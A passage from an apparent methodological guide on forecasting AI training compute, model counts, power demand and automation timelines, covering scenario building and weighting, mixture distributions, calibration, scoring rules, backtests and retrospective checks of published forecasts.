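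METR tested each parameter while drawing the others at random, so the results didn't depend on a single baseline. Two parameters delayed 99% automation the most: β, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and 1/v, which measures how slowly better AI leads to more automation. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, moved the median date only to 2034. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. At 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. The division of research between labour and compute hardly mattered, because both grow quickly.

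The simpler model's median of 2032 was close to the AI Futures Project's forecasts at the time, so the more complicated parts of the larger model may not have been essential to its conclusion. But the simpler model took many of its parameter values from other timelines models, so it could easily share errors with the larger one.

When two model structures disagree and neither is clearly wrong, the simulation can choose between them at random in each draw. The choice of structure then has an index like any other input. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an accelerating curve with a mean date of 2029 and a steady one with a mean of 2034, each with a standard deviation of three years. The gap between the means adds 2.5² = 6.25 to a variance of 9, so the choice of curve accounts for 41% of the total variance. A forecaster who picked one curve would report a standard deviation of 3 years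 instead of 3.9, and would probably be wrong about the central date by two and a half years or more.

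## Building scenarios and giving them weights

A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about the future, which the forecaster may or may not give a probability. A simulation can give a regulator a range, such as the 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2028. A scenario with 306 models would also describe how much companies spent, how many of them could afford large runs, and where the electricity came from, which lets people plan for a named case.

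Scenarios also keep linked assumptions together. In a simulation, the forecaster has to specify a correlation for every pair of linked inputs, and seven inputs make 21 pairs. It is often easier to imagine an investment boom and estimate spending, chip prices and the number of developers during it. Energy planners, who have to commit early, can also test a plan against each scenario.

### From a list of inputs to a few cases

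Building a set of scenarios takes five steps:

1. Choose inputs that strongly affect the result and that readers can interpret.
2. Give each input a few levels.
3. Combine the levels and remove combinations that can't occur together.
4. Add up the resources that each scenario needs and compare them with the likely supply.
5. Decide whether to give the scenarios probabilities.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, followed the first three steps for a set of AI scenarios it finished in April 2025. It started with 25 inputs and kept nine, dropping those that mostly act through the others, such as a global recession, and those that mostly follow from them, such as job losses. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, for example whether AI agents can make AI research three times as fast, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded many by looking for pairs and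 triples of answers that don't fit together, then grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

Some of the discarded combinations contradict themselves. For example, an American company can't be a year ahead of every rival if the US leads China by less than a year. But the team also dropped futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. That choice is reasonable for a set of stories, but it makes probabilities hard to assign later because the remaining scenarios no longer cover all the likely outcomes.

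The levels can also be too close together. In these scenarios, the compute used in the largest training run grows between 2.5x and 3.5x a year at first and more slowly later. Epoch AI estimates the recent trend at about 5x a year, so even the fastest scenario starts below it.

### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI followed every step except the last in its 2025 study of compute thresholds, which supplied the cluster costs for the worked example of the largest training run. The study forecasts the number of notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise significant. A model that developers build by further training an existing one doesn't count separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one.

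The calculation has six inputs. Cluster cost, hardware performance per dollar and run length determine the size of the largest run each year. The fourth input is how compute has been distributed across models since 2010, relative to the largest run. Epoch AI adjusts that distribution so that a chosen number of models, the fifth input, have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The sixth input is the number of models it expects developers to release that year. Epoch AI draws that many models from the distribution and counts those above a compute threshold.

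Epoch AI varied three of the six inputs between scenarios. It did not vary the spread of compute, even though that input ranked above investment in its sensitivity tests, because readers can picture a $1 trillion cluster more easily than a differently shaped distribution.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
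| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending, perhaps because AI progress disappoints them. Only one or two developers can afford to spend that much. The median scenario extends past trends, including 18% annual growth in the number of notable models. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation, and the money reaches many developers. The number of notable models grows 25% a year, on the assumption that the apparent decline since 2021 is entirely due to late reporting.

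On March 24, 2025, Epoch AI also asked 13 of its staff to give a median and 10th and 90th percentiles for two of the inputs, investment in the largest run in 2028 and the number of models near that size in 2027. The scenarios roughly match the average answers, which shows that the levels fit the staff's judgment but is weak evidence that the judgment is right. Epoch AI had also chosen one of the aggressive levels partly to agree with an earlier staff forecast.

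If each low level is roughly a 10th percentile and the inputs are independent, all three would be that low in only about one case in a thousand. The inputs probably move together to some extent, which makes the scenario more likely, but Epoch AI notes that low investment and highly concentrated compute are not necessarily likely to occur together. It combined them because they give the lowest count.

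### What the 80% bands leave out

Epoch AI draws an 80% band around the model count in each scenario to cover uncertainty about performance per dollar, run length and the spread of compute. Within a scenario, cluster cost, the number of models released and the number near the largest run each follow a single path. The band around 235 therefore applies only if the largest cluster costs $200 billion and developers release 162 notable models in 2030. Treating it as an 80% interval for the actual number of models would be far too confident, since the aggressive count is almost nine times the conservative one.

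The scenarios count only notable models, which adds an error that neither the bands nor the scenarios include. By 2030, the largest run in the median scenario is about a thousand times the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimates that this far below the largest run, there could be at least four times as many models in total as notable ones. The median scenario's 235 notable models could then mean more than 900 in total, well above the aggressive scenario's count. For a regulator whose rules cover every model above the threshold, this error matters more than the choice between the median and aggressive scenarios.

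### Checking total resources

A scenario's cluster cost covers only the largest training run. In the median scenario, all the year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. To check whether there would be enough electricity, Epoch AI added up the computation in every projected run, calculated how many leading chips could do it in a year, and multiplied by the power each chip uses.

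The first versions of the scenarios failed this test, so Epoch AI cut the aggressive cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. It also cut the median cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion, which moved that scenario further from the trend it is supposed to extend. Growth from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion five years later is 2.3x a year, while Epoch AI puts the historical trend at about 3x a year.

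With the lower costs, training would need about 50 gigawatts (GW) in 2030 in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected about 100 GW to be available for all AI worldwide. Forecasts from the research organisation RAND ranged from 45 to 327 GW, with a highest estimate of around 700 GW. The aggressive scenario would therefore need supply to reach RAND's highest estimate and nearly all of it to go to training, which Epoch AI calls "plausible but unlikely".

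"Unlikely" now seems the more accurate part of that phrase. In the IEA's central projection, all the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, draw an average of only 108 GW in 2030. The largest single cluster also seems too large. By the worked example's method, it would draw about 29 GW, but Epoch AI and EPRI later forecast 4 to 16 GW for the largest run.

A failed check doesn't show which assumption to change. The aggressive scenario's largest cluster costs five times as much as the median scenario's, but the scenario's training runs need 14 times as much power, mainly because 56 models come close to the largest run, compared with 11 in the median scenario. Epoch AI could have reduced the number of these models instead of the cluster's cost.

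Besides power, the supply of memory and chips also limits which scenarios are plausible. The IEA (2026) reports that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the rate in its central case. A scenario with much faster growth before 2028 would need more memory than manufacturers can supply. According to CIO Dive, the consulting firm London Economics found that the US data center demand projected in regional forecasts would take 90% of the world's chips through 2030, which the firm called unrealistic.

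### A grid of nine scenarios

A scenario grid combines a few levels of one input with a few levels of another. The one below combines Epoch AI's three cluster costs with three rates of algorithmic progress. The rates are 1.8x and 5.3x a year, which are the ends of the range Epoch AI cites, and 3x, which is close to the middle. The calculation uses four years of progress and the same amount of computation per dollar for every cluster. Each entry is effective compute as a multiple of the value in the middle cell.

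| Cluster cost | 1.8x a year | 3x a year | 5.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| $200 billion | 0.13 | 1 | 9.7 |
| $1 trillion | 0.65 | 5 | 49 |

The top right cell, for example, is (30 / 200) × (5.3 / 3)⁴ ≈ 1.5. A $30 billion cluster with fast progress has more than twice the effective compute of a $1 trillion cluster with slow progress. The results range over a factor of 2,500, with algorithmic progress contributing a factor of 75 and cluster cost a factor of 33. A forecaster who varied only spending would miss the larger source of uncertainty.

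To assign probabilities to scenarios, the forecaster first gives weights to the levels of each input, such as 25% for low, 50% for middle and 25% for high. A weight of 25% on $30 billion covers all the costs closer to $30 billion than to $200 billion, not just that exact cost. In the worked example, $30 billion and $1 trillion were the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. Cutting that distribution at the geometric midpoints between the three costs gives 28%, 48% and 24%, which is close to the weights above. For algorithmic progress, the weights are a judgment.

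If the inputs are independent, each cell's probability is the product of its two weights. A corner gets 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, and the middle cell gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A simple way to add a correlation of 0.5 without changing the weights on each axis is to average these probabilities with those for perfectly matched inputs, where low always goes with low and high with high.

| Type of cell | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation −0.5 |
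|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Each of the four cells with one input at its middle level | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Each corner with both inputs low or both high | 6.25% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Each corner with one input low and one high | 6.25% | 3.1% | 15.6% |

The correlation of 0.5 raises the probability of the largest result, 49 times the middle cell, from 6.25% to 15.6%. It also raises the mean from 5.3 to 9.0 times the middle cell, while the median stays at 1.

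Growth in compute and algorithmic progress are probably positively correlated, because research also uses compute, and Epoch AI notes that investment and algorithmic progress seem to have grown together recently. But Epoch AI also describes how the correlation could become negative. If AI capabilities stopped improving beyond some amount of effective compute, faster algorithmic progress would mean reaching that point sooner, and investors would presumably cut back.

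Removing cells can unintentionally change the inputs' weights. Suppose the forecaster decides that the two corners with one low and one high input are impossible, deletes them and scales up the rest to total 100%. The weight on a $30 billion cluster then falls from 25% to 21%, even though nothing about clusters has changed. To keep the original weights, the forecaster can move the deleted probability to the other two corners, which then get 12.5% each. The correlation is again 0.5, but the largest result now has a probability of 12.5% instead of 15.6%. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the probability of an extreme case.

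### Combining scenarios into one distribution

Once scenarios have weights, a mixture distribution combines them into a single forecast:

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y)

Here wᵢ is the weight of scenario i and pᵢ is the distribution of the result within it. For each draw, a simulation picks scenario i with probability wᵢ and then draws the remaining inputs within that scenario. It can handle competing model structures the same way. The variance of the mixture is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of the scenarios' means.

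Suppose Epoch AI's three scenarios have weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and each 80% band extends a factor of 1.5 either side of its central count. The band around the median scenario then runs from 157 to 353 models, while the 80% interval for the mixture of all three scenarios runs from about 56 to 570. On a log scale, differences between scenarios account for 86% of the mixture's variance, and the spread within scenarios accounts for the other 14%.

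The upper end of the forecast depends heavily on the weights. The power check suggests that a 25% weight is too high for the aggressive scenario. Moving 15 percentage points from that scenario to the median one lowers the 90th percentile from about 570 to about 420.

A mixture of a few narrow scenarios leaves artificial gaps between them. In this example, the probability of a count between 92 and 156 models is only 7% because that range lies between the conservative and median bands, but nothing about AI development makes a count of 120 unlikely. The forecaster can fill the gap by adding intermediate scenarios, or by drawing cluster cost and the other varied inputs from continuous distributions and keeping the named scenarios as examples for readers.

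A mixture also gives almost no probability to results beyond its most extreme scenarios, which is risky when forecasts change quickly. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF raised its projection of US data center demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 GW in seven months. Rhodium Group found that recent estimates of data center demand exceeded the largest ones from a year earlier. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, give scenarios for 2030 in which data centers use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity, so the highest is only 1.6 times the lowest. BloombergNEF's projection is for a later year, but a single revision multiplied it by 1.8. A forecaster who weights a set of scenarios should reserve some probability for results outside all of them.

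### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Readers often supply a probability when the forecaster doesn't. In a working paper, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh examined how companies might finance 188 GW of US data centers by 2032. Building them would cost nearly $9 trillion, or an average of 3.2% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032. The appendix presents the buildout as a scenario, but people online repeated the 3.2% as what data centers would require. In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, published by the Technology Policy Institute, Greenstein (2026) objects that a scenario follows from its assumptions, while a forecast considers what is likely and assigns probabilities to several outcomes. Greenstein thinks about half of the 3.2% is plausible. Even Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, described a similar figure of 2.8% as an estimate of what AI investment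 could average. Calling the buildout a scenario evidently didn't prevent these readings, though a stated probability might have if people had repeated it along with the percentage.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes four cases for data centers without giving any of them a probability. They differ widely by 2035:

- **Base**, its central projection: about 1,200 terawatt-hours
- **Lift-Off**, with faster adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks: more than 1,700
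- **High Efficiency**, with as much AI use as in Base but less electricity for each task: about 970
- **Headwinds**, with slower adoption and delays in construction: about 700

The IEA nevertheless indicates which scenarios it considers more likely. It calls Base a balanced assessment, and it explains in its 2026 update that bottlenecks are reducing the likelihood of more aggressive scenarios in the near term. But a planner can't put "reducing the likelihood" into a calculation. Suppose a utility is deciding whether to build enough capacity for Lift-Off, and a shortage would cost five times as much as leaving the extra capacity idle. The utility should build if the probability of Lift-Off is above 1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%. The IEA's wording is compatible with both 5% and 30%, so it doesn't tell the utility whether to build.

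The four cases would also need revising before anyone could weight them. High Efficiency assumes Base levels of AI use, so no case combines rapid adoption with high efficiency. If the efficiency gains also cut Lift-Off's electricity use by 15%, that future would need about 1,450 terawatt-hours. Weights that add up to 100% across the four published cases would give this plausible future no probability.

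RAND's forecasts use labels that sound like probabilities. According to Utility Dive, RAND's "medium confidence" forecast for AI power demand in 2030 was 130 GW, and its "upper confidence" forecast was 347 GW. A reader can't tell from the second label whether 347 GW is a 75th percentile or a 99th. Others also drop the lower figure when they cite the range. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* says that AI data centers may need "up to 327 GW" by 2030. It attributes this demand to continued exponential growth in chip supply, a condition as important as the figure itself.

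Schneider Electric, whose report called RAND's upper forecast extreme, has its own 2030 scenarios, which range from 16 to 65 GW. Even the highest is half of RAND's middle forecast. Scenarios without probabilities are hard to prove wrong, so the disagreement can persist indefinitely. ITU expected AI data centers to reach about 21 GW of capacity in 2025, so Schneider's lowest scenario for 2030 already looks out of date, although capacity and actual demand aren't quite the same.

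The case against probabilities is strongest for scenarios that depend on what their readers do. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods and decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about how their decisions could lead to each future. Several of its scenarios depend on whether governments sign a safety agreement, and a minister who reads that an agreement has a 10% chance may take this as a reason not to try. A scenario's probability is also easy to misread, because a detailed story with many events is very unlikely as a whole, even if the broad type of future it represents is fairly likely.

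Some planning methods don't need probabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) recommends studying a wide range of futures instead of a single most likely one. It cites a Washington State power system that relied on a poor demand forecast and couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. The article also recommends choosing plans that would cause little regret in any of the futures studied. Upfront deposits from data center companies are one such plan, because they protect other customers if the demand never appears. But planners can't prepare for every conceivable future, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

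Forecasters could resolve much of the dispute by making a separate forecast for each choice open to the reader and assigning probabilities to everything else. A utility can't control whether investors pay for a $1 trillion cluster, so it needs a probability for that. A legislature deciding whether to restrict large training runs needs two forecasts, one with the restriction and one without, each with its own probabilities. Epoch AI's study provides only the forecast without a restriction, because its counts don't account for any effect of regulation on the number of models.

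## Testing forecasts against what happened

The only way to check the judgments in a forecast is to compare the forecast with what happened. This is difficult for AI compute because most published forecasts are less than two years old and many of the outcomes are themselves estimates.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten, so a single miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration.

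Suppose one forecaster is calibrated and another is overconfident, with "90%" intervals that contain the outcome only 70% of the time. If each publishes five independent 90% intervals, the calibrated forecaster has a 59% chance of getting all five right, and the overconfident one still has a 17% chance. With 20 forecasts, the chances fall to 12% and 0.08%, so a perfect record would be strong evidence against overconfidence.

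AI forecasters rarely have 20 independent forecasts. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals for the number of AI models above five compute thresholds at the end of each year from 2025 to 2028. That makes 20 intervals, but eight of them run from zero to zero because their thresholds are so high. The other 12 all depend on the same growth rate for total compute. The model counts are also cumulative, so a model released in 2025 is included in all four years. If compute grows more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed, most of the 12 will miss in the same direction.

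A set of n correlated forecasts is roughly equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between whether one interval contains its outcome and whether another does. With 12 intervals and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts, so the whole table would test calibration barely better than a single forecast.

### Scoring rules

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone could give nine 90% intervals that are far too wide and one that is far too narrow, and still be right nine times in ten. A scoring rule rewards precision as well as calibration. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe.

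For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim certainty. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes false certainty much more severely.

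Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave a probability below 4% to the 1.7x speed-up that METR's estimate for Anthropic later implied. If that estimate is right, the forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92 and a logarithmic score of at least 3.2. A 50% forecast would have scored better, at 0.25 and 0.69. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and events with a 4% probability still happen one time in 25.

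The interval score does the same job for ranges. On a log scale, the score for a 90% interval from l to u is

ln(u / l) + 20 × (log distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

The first term penalizes a wide interval, and the second penalizes a miss. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 45 to 148. The outcomes below are hypothetical.

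| 90% interval | Hypothetical outcome | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 148 | 100 | ln(148 / 45) ≈ 1.19 |
| 45 to 148 | 160 | 1.19 + 20 × ln(160 / 148) ≈ 2.75 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 100 or 160 | ln(1,000 / 10) ≈ 4.6 |

The narrow range would score better than the vague one for any outcome between about 38 and 175, even outcomes outside the narrow range.

The multiplier of 20 gives the forecaster a reason to report the interval honestly. If the forecaster raises the top of the interval by a small amount on the log scale, the width penalty rises by that amount. The expected penalty for a miss falls by 20 times that amount multiplied by the probability that the outcome is above the top. The two changes balance when that probability is 1 in 20, so the best top to report is the forecaster's true 95th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best bottom is the 5th percentile.

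The interval score multiplies the distance of a miss by 10 for an 80% interval and by 20 for a 90% interval, so the two scores aren't comparable until the forecaster converts one interval to the other. Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 is 0 to 5. Because a log scale can't handle zero, the forecaster has to score that interval using ordinary counts or add a small constant to every number.

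### Backtests

A backtest checks a forecasting method without waiting for new outcomes, by fitting it to data up to some past date and comparing its predictions with later data. Epoch AI backtested its method for predicting the number of notable models. With data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four compute thresholds. With data only up to 2019, before large language models took off, the average error was 8.5.

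The backtest used a simplified version of the method that extended the average past trend in training compute, whereas the published forecast calculates the size of the largest training run from investment, chips and run length. The backtest therefore does not measure how well Epoch AI can predict investment. Both versions of the backtest also make predictions for the same year, and Epoch AI's data for recent years are incomplete, so some of the error may come from models missing from the data.

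An average miss of 5 models is hard to interpret without the true counts. For 2023, Epoch AI's database has 44 notable base models with known training compute. A miss of 5 is an error of 1.1x if the prediction is 40 and the true count is 45, but more than 2x if the prediction is 9 and the true count is 4. The average also measures only the accuracy of the central prediction. To test calibration, Epoch AI would have to report how often the 80% bands contained the true counts.

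Kumar and Manning tested their intervals by running their model for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the database. Each cell below gives the actual count, followed by the model's 90% interval.

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 (0 to 4) | 9 (8 to 27) | 29 (19 to 60) | 54 (36 to 128) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 3 (0 to 3) | 8 (3 to 10) | 19 (13 to 44) |
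| 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 4 (0 to 5) |

All 12 counts are inside their intervals, and so are 12 more counts of models close in size to the largest run. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that their intervals will contain the future counts, but the evidence is weaker than that. They had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check mostly shows that the model can reproduce the data it was fitted to.

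The forecasters also changed the model between the test and the forecast. In the test, they treated the largest run's share of the year's training compute as equally likely to be anything from 5% to 50%, with a median of 27.5%. For 2025 to 2028, they switched to a lognormal distribution with a median of about 16%, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. The change is reasonable, but the test didn't evaluate the new distribution.

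Errors in linked forecasts also moved together in these results. All three counts of models near the largest run were below the forecasting model's median in 2020, while all nine counts from 2021 to 2023 were at or above it.

The year 2024 is a slightly better test because Kumar and Manning left it out of the fit. Their method gave 18 to 27 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 23, and Epoch AI's data had 24. However, they still used the data to set the size of that year's largest model.

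### Counting models since 2025

Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Nobody can check this forecast yet, but their forecasts for earlier years can be checked sooner, and Epoch AI published medians for three of the same dates.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
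|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |

As of April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, inside Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64.

Later counts are harder to use because companies disclose less. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. A hypothetical database count of 12 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. But if the database had compute figures for only half of the models that large, the true number would be 24, which is their median.

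Reporting lag also makes early counts too low. A paper can qualify as notable by reaching 1,000 citations, which may take years. When Epoch AI looked at a year-old copy of its database, the apparent decline in notable models started earlier than in the current copy, which suggests that later additions filled the gap. A count made soon after a year ends therefore tends to favour the lower of two forecasts.

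The largest run is easier to check than the number of models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in the database at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. The database has no model above 10^27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the number of models above that threshold at the end of 2026 had a median of 2 and an interval of 0 to 5, which includes the recorded count of zero. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were 7% higher, the count would be one.

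In 2024, Epoch AI published a range of 4x to 5x a year for growth in training compute. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would have produced a run of 2.6 × 10^27 to 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest run in the database implies growth of only 3.0x a year since GPT-4. Either the trend has slowed or the largest runs are missing from the data. Some probably are missing, because the seven largest models in the database come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, and none from Anthropic, which had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

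The end of 2027 will be the first good opportunity to tell the two forecasts apart, because Epoch AI's median of 80 for that date is almost the same as Kumar and Manning's 95th percentile. Even then, calculating an interval score for Epoch AI's scenarios will require assigning them weights.

### Dean's compute forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100e of AI compute at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Before scoring this against Epoch AI's estimates, a forecaster has to check that both use the same unit.

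Dean converts chips using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds. Most chips run half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so the two methods usually give the same answer. Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. This excludes Nvidia's H20, but H20s add little to the total computing power.

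Whether to count chips sold or chips in use matters more. Dean describes the stock as "available" but calculates it from production, so sales are the closer match. The table's figures for the end of 2026 are projections. They assume the stock grows 2.6× during 2026, the yearly growth in computing capacity that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

| End of | Dean's forecast | Chips sold | Chips in use, with a one-quarter delay |
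|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million | about 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 52 million | about 41 million |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was 10% too low measured by sales and about 12% too high measured by chips in use. The forecast for 2026 looks 23% too low by sales and almost exactly right by chips in use. These errors are small for a quantity that more than doubles each year, and they are no larger than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates.

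The 2025 result was partly luck. Dean put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, while Epoch AI's figures imply 6.7 million, so the starting level was probably about 27% too high. Dean then expected the stock to grow 2.1x in 2025, and it tripled. The two errors nearly cancelled. (Epoch AI's data leave out some older chips, which accounts for part of the difference in starting levels.)

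The total also hides larger errors for individual companies. Adding Dean's projected 2025 gains to the 2024 estimates gives Google 4.0 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 million. Meta's forecast was 2.7 million, compared with an estimate of 2.3 million. xAI's forecast was about 1.5 million, more than twice the 635,000 that Epoch AI estimates it had running. That forecast relied on announced spending of about $30 billion, and xAI may have received or installed many of the chips later than planned.

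Dean's forecast looks much less accurate for power than for chip count. It put AI data centers at 15 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, while Europe 2031, a scenario project about AI in Europe, estimates that capacity was about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026. Some of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual use. But Dean assumed that each H100e added in 2025 would need only 750 watts, less than Blackwell chips need with their surrounding equipment. Scoring only the chip count would miss this error, which matters most to electricity planners.

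These comparisons can show the size of Dean's errors but can't test calibration, because Dean published single numbers. The same is true of Epoch AI's projection of the big cloud companies' capital spending. It has been accurate so far, but accuracy while spending follows a smooth trend is little evidence of how well the forecaster would anticipate a break.

### Revisions to long-range forecasts

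In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that global AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. In later work, it expects slower growth, mainly because the supply of lithography machines is limited. Europe 2031 adopts that assumption and projects about 370 GW by 2031, with growth slowing to 1.25x a year by then. Dividing 370 by 1.25 gives about 300 GW for 2030, roughly a third less than the original forecast.

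This downward revision came even though compute had grown faster than Dean expected in 2025. The two are consistent because fast growth now is weak evidence of how many lithography machines will exist in 2030. For the same reason, a good record over one or two years does little to support the same forecaster's 2030 figure.

A series of revisions can reveal a problem with a forecast before the outcome is known. Forecasters who expect to revise a date in one direction should revise it now, so their revisions should be about equally likely to go either way. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project delayed its forecast date for full automation of coding by three to five years, then moved it earlier several times in 2026. The repeated moves in the same direction in 2026 may mean that the forecasters were updating too slowly, but they may also share one cause, faster progress than expected.

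### Looking back at timeline forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050 for transformative AI, and Tom Davidson's takeoff model originally gave 2040 for AI that could do essentially all human cognitive work. Neither date has arrived, so we can only score the forecasts' inputs so far. The AI Futures Project's forecasters say that compute and algorithmic progress have both been faster than Davidson's model assumed. Updating those inputs, without changing the model's equations, moves its median about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

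Cotra's forecast depended on the same two inputs, and a simple calculation shows how sensitive such a date is to them. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait to reach a fixed requirement is inversely proportional to the logarithm of that factor. A 30-year wait from 2020 shrinks to 15 years if the logarithm doubles, which moves 2050 to 2035. (Growth wasn't constant in either model, so this is only a rough guide.)

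Faster growth in inputs doesn't show that Cotra and Davidson assumed the right compute requirements. If the true requirement is higher than either assumed, it could offset some of the faster growth, just as Dean's two errors offset each other.

Older forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was clearly wrong, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record for the method. The later predictions look plausible now, but their dates have not passed, and people tend to remember old forecasts that still look plausible.

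### Allowing for model error

A simulation's interval covers only the uncertainty that the forecaster put into it. Kumar and Manning state that their intervals reflect uncertain inputs but not the models missing from Epoch AI's database. They suggest using the full interval as some protection against undercounting. This helps a planner who would otherwise use the median, but it leaves less of the interval to cover the uncertain inputs.

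One correction is to add a separate error term for the model. Suppose past tests suggest that the model is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which we treat as one standard deviation on the log scale. Kumar and Manning's interval of 45 to 148 has a log standard deviation of 0.36. Combining the two gives √(0.36² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 0.54, which widens the interval to about 33 to 200. The wider interval would score 1.79 whether the outcome was 100 or 160. The original would score better at 100 (1.19) but worse at 160 (2.75).

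Another correction is to allow some probability that the forecasting model is badly wrong. A forecaster could give 80% of the weight to the original distribution and 20% to a distribution with the same median but three times the spread. The 90% interval is then about 35 to 193, almost the same as before, but the extremes differ much more. The 99th percentile, for example, is about 490 models, compared with 290 under the first method. This mixture is the better choice when the main worry is a rare but serious failure, such as a change in how developers train models.

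Forecasters also adjust model results using their own judgment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's inputs to the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027.

Lifland's earlier adjustment to a model's forecast had seemed to work. The AI 2027 timelines model had given Lifland a median of December 2028, Lifland had chosen 2030 instead, and the improved model later gave dates closer to 2030 than to 2028. But progress in 2026 was faster than expected. By late that year, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than full automation of coding, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, coding automation could arrive before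 the 10th percentile that Lifland gave in December 2025. Allowing for unknown mistakes should usually widen the range at both ends, because a model can omit factors that speed progress up as well as ones that slow it down.

### Keeping dated versions

Nobody can score a forecast that its author has overwritten. An interactive tool that always shows the latest numbers is convenient for readers but destroys the record unless the forecaster also saves each version. The saved version should include the percentiles, the inputs and the code, along with enough detail for someone else to decide the outcome. For one of Kumar and Manning's forecasts, the entry might look like this:

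| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | April 24, 2025 |
| Quantity | Models released by the end of 2028 with training compute above 10^26 FLOP |
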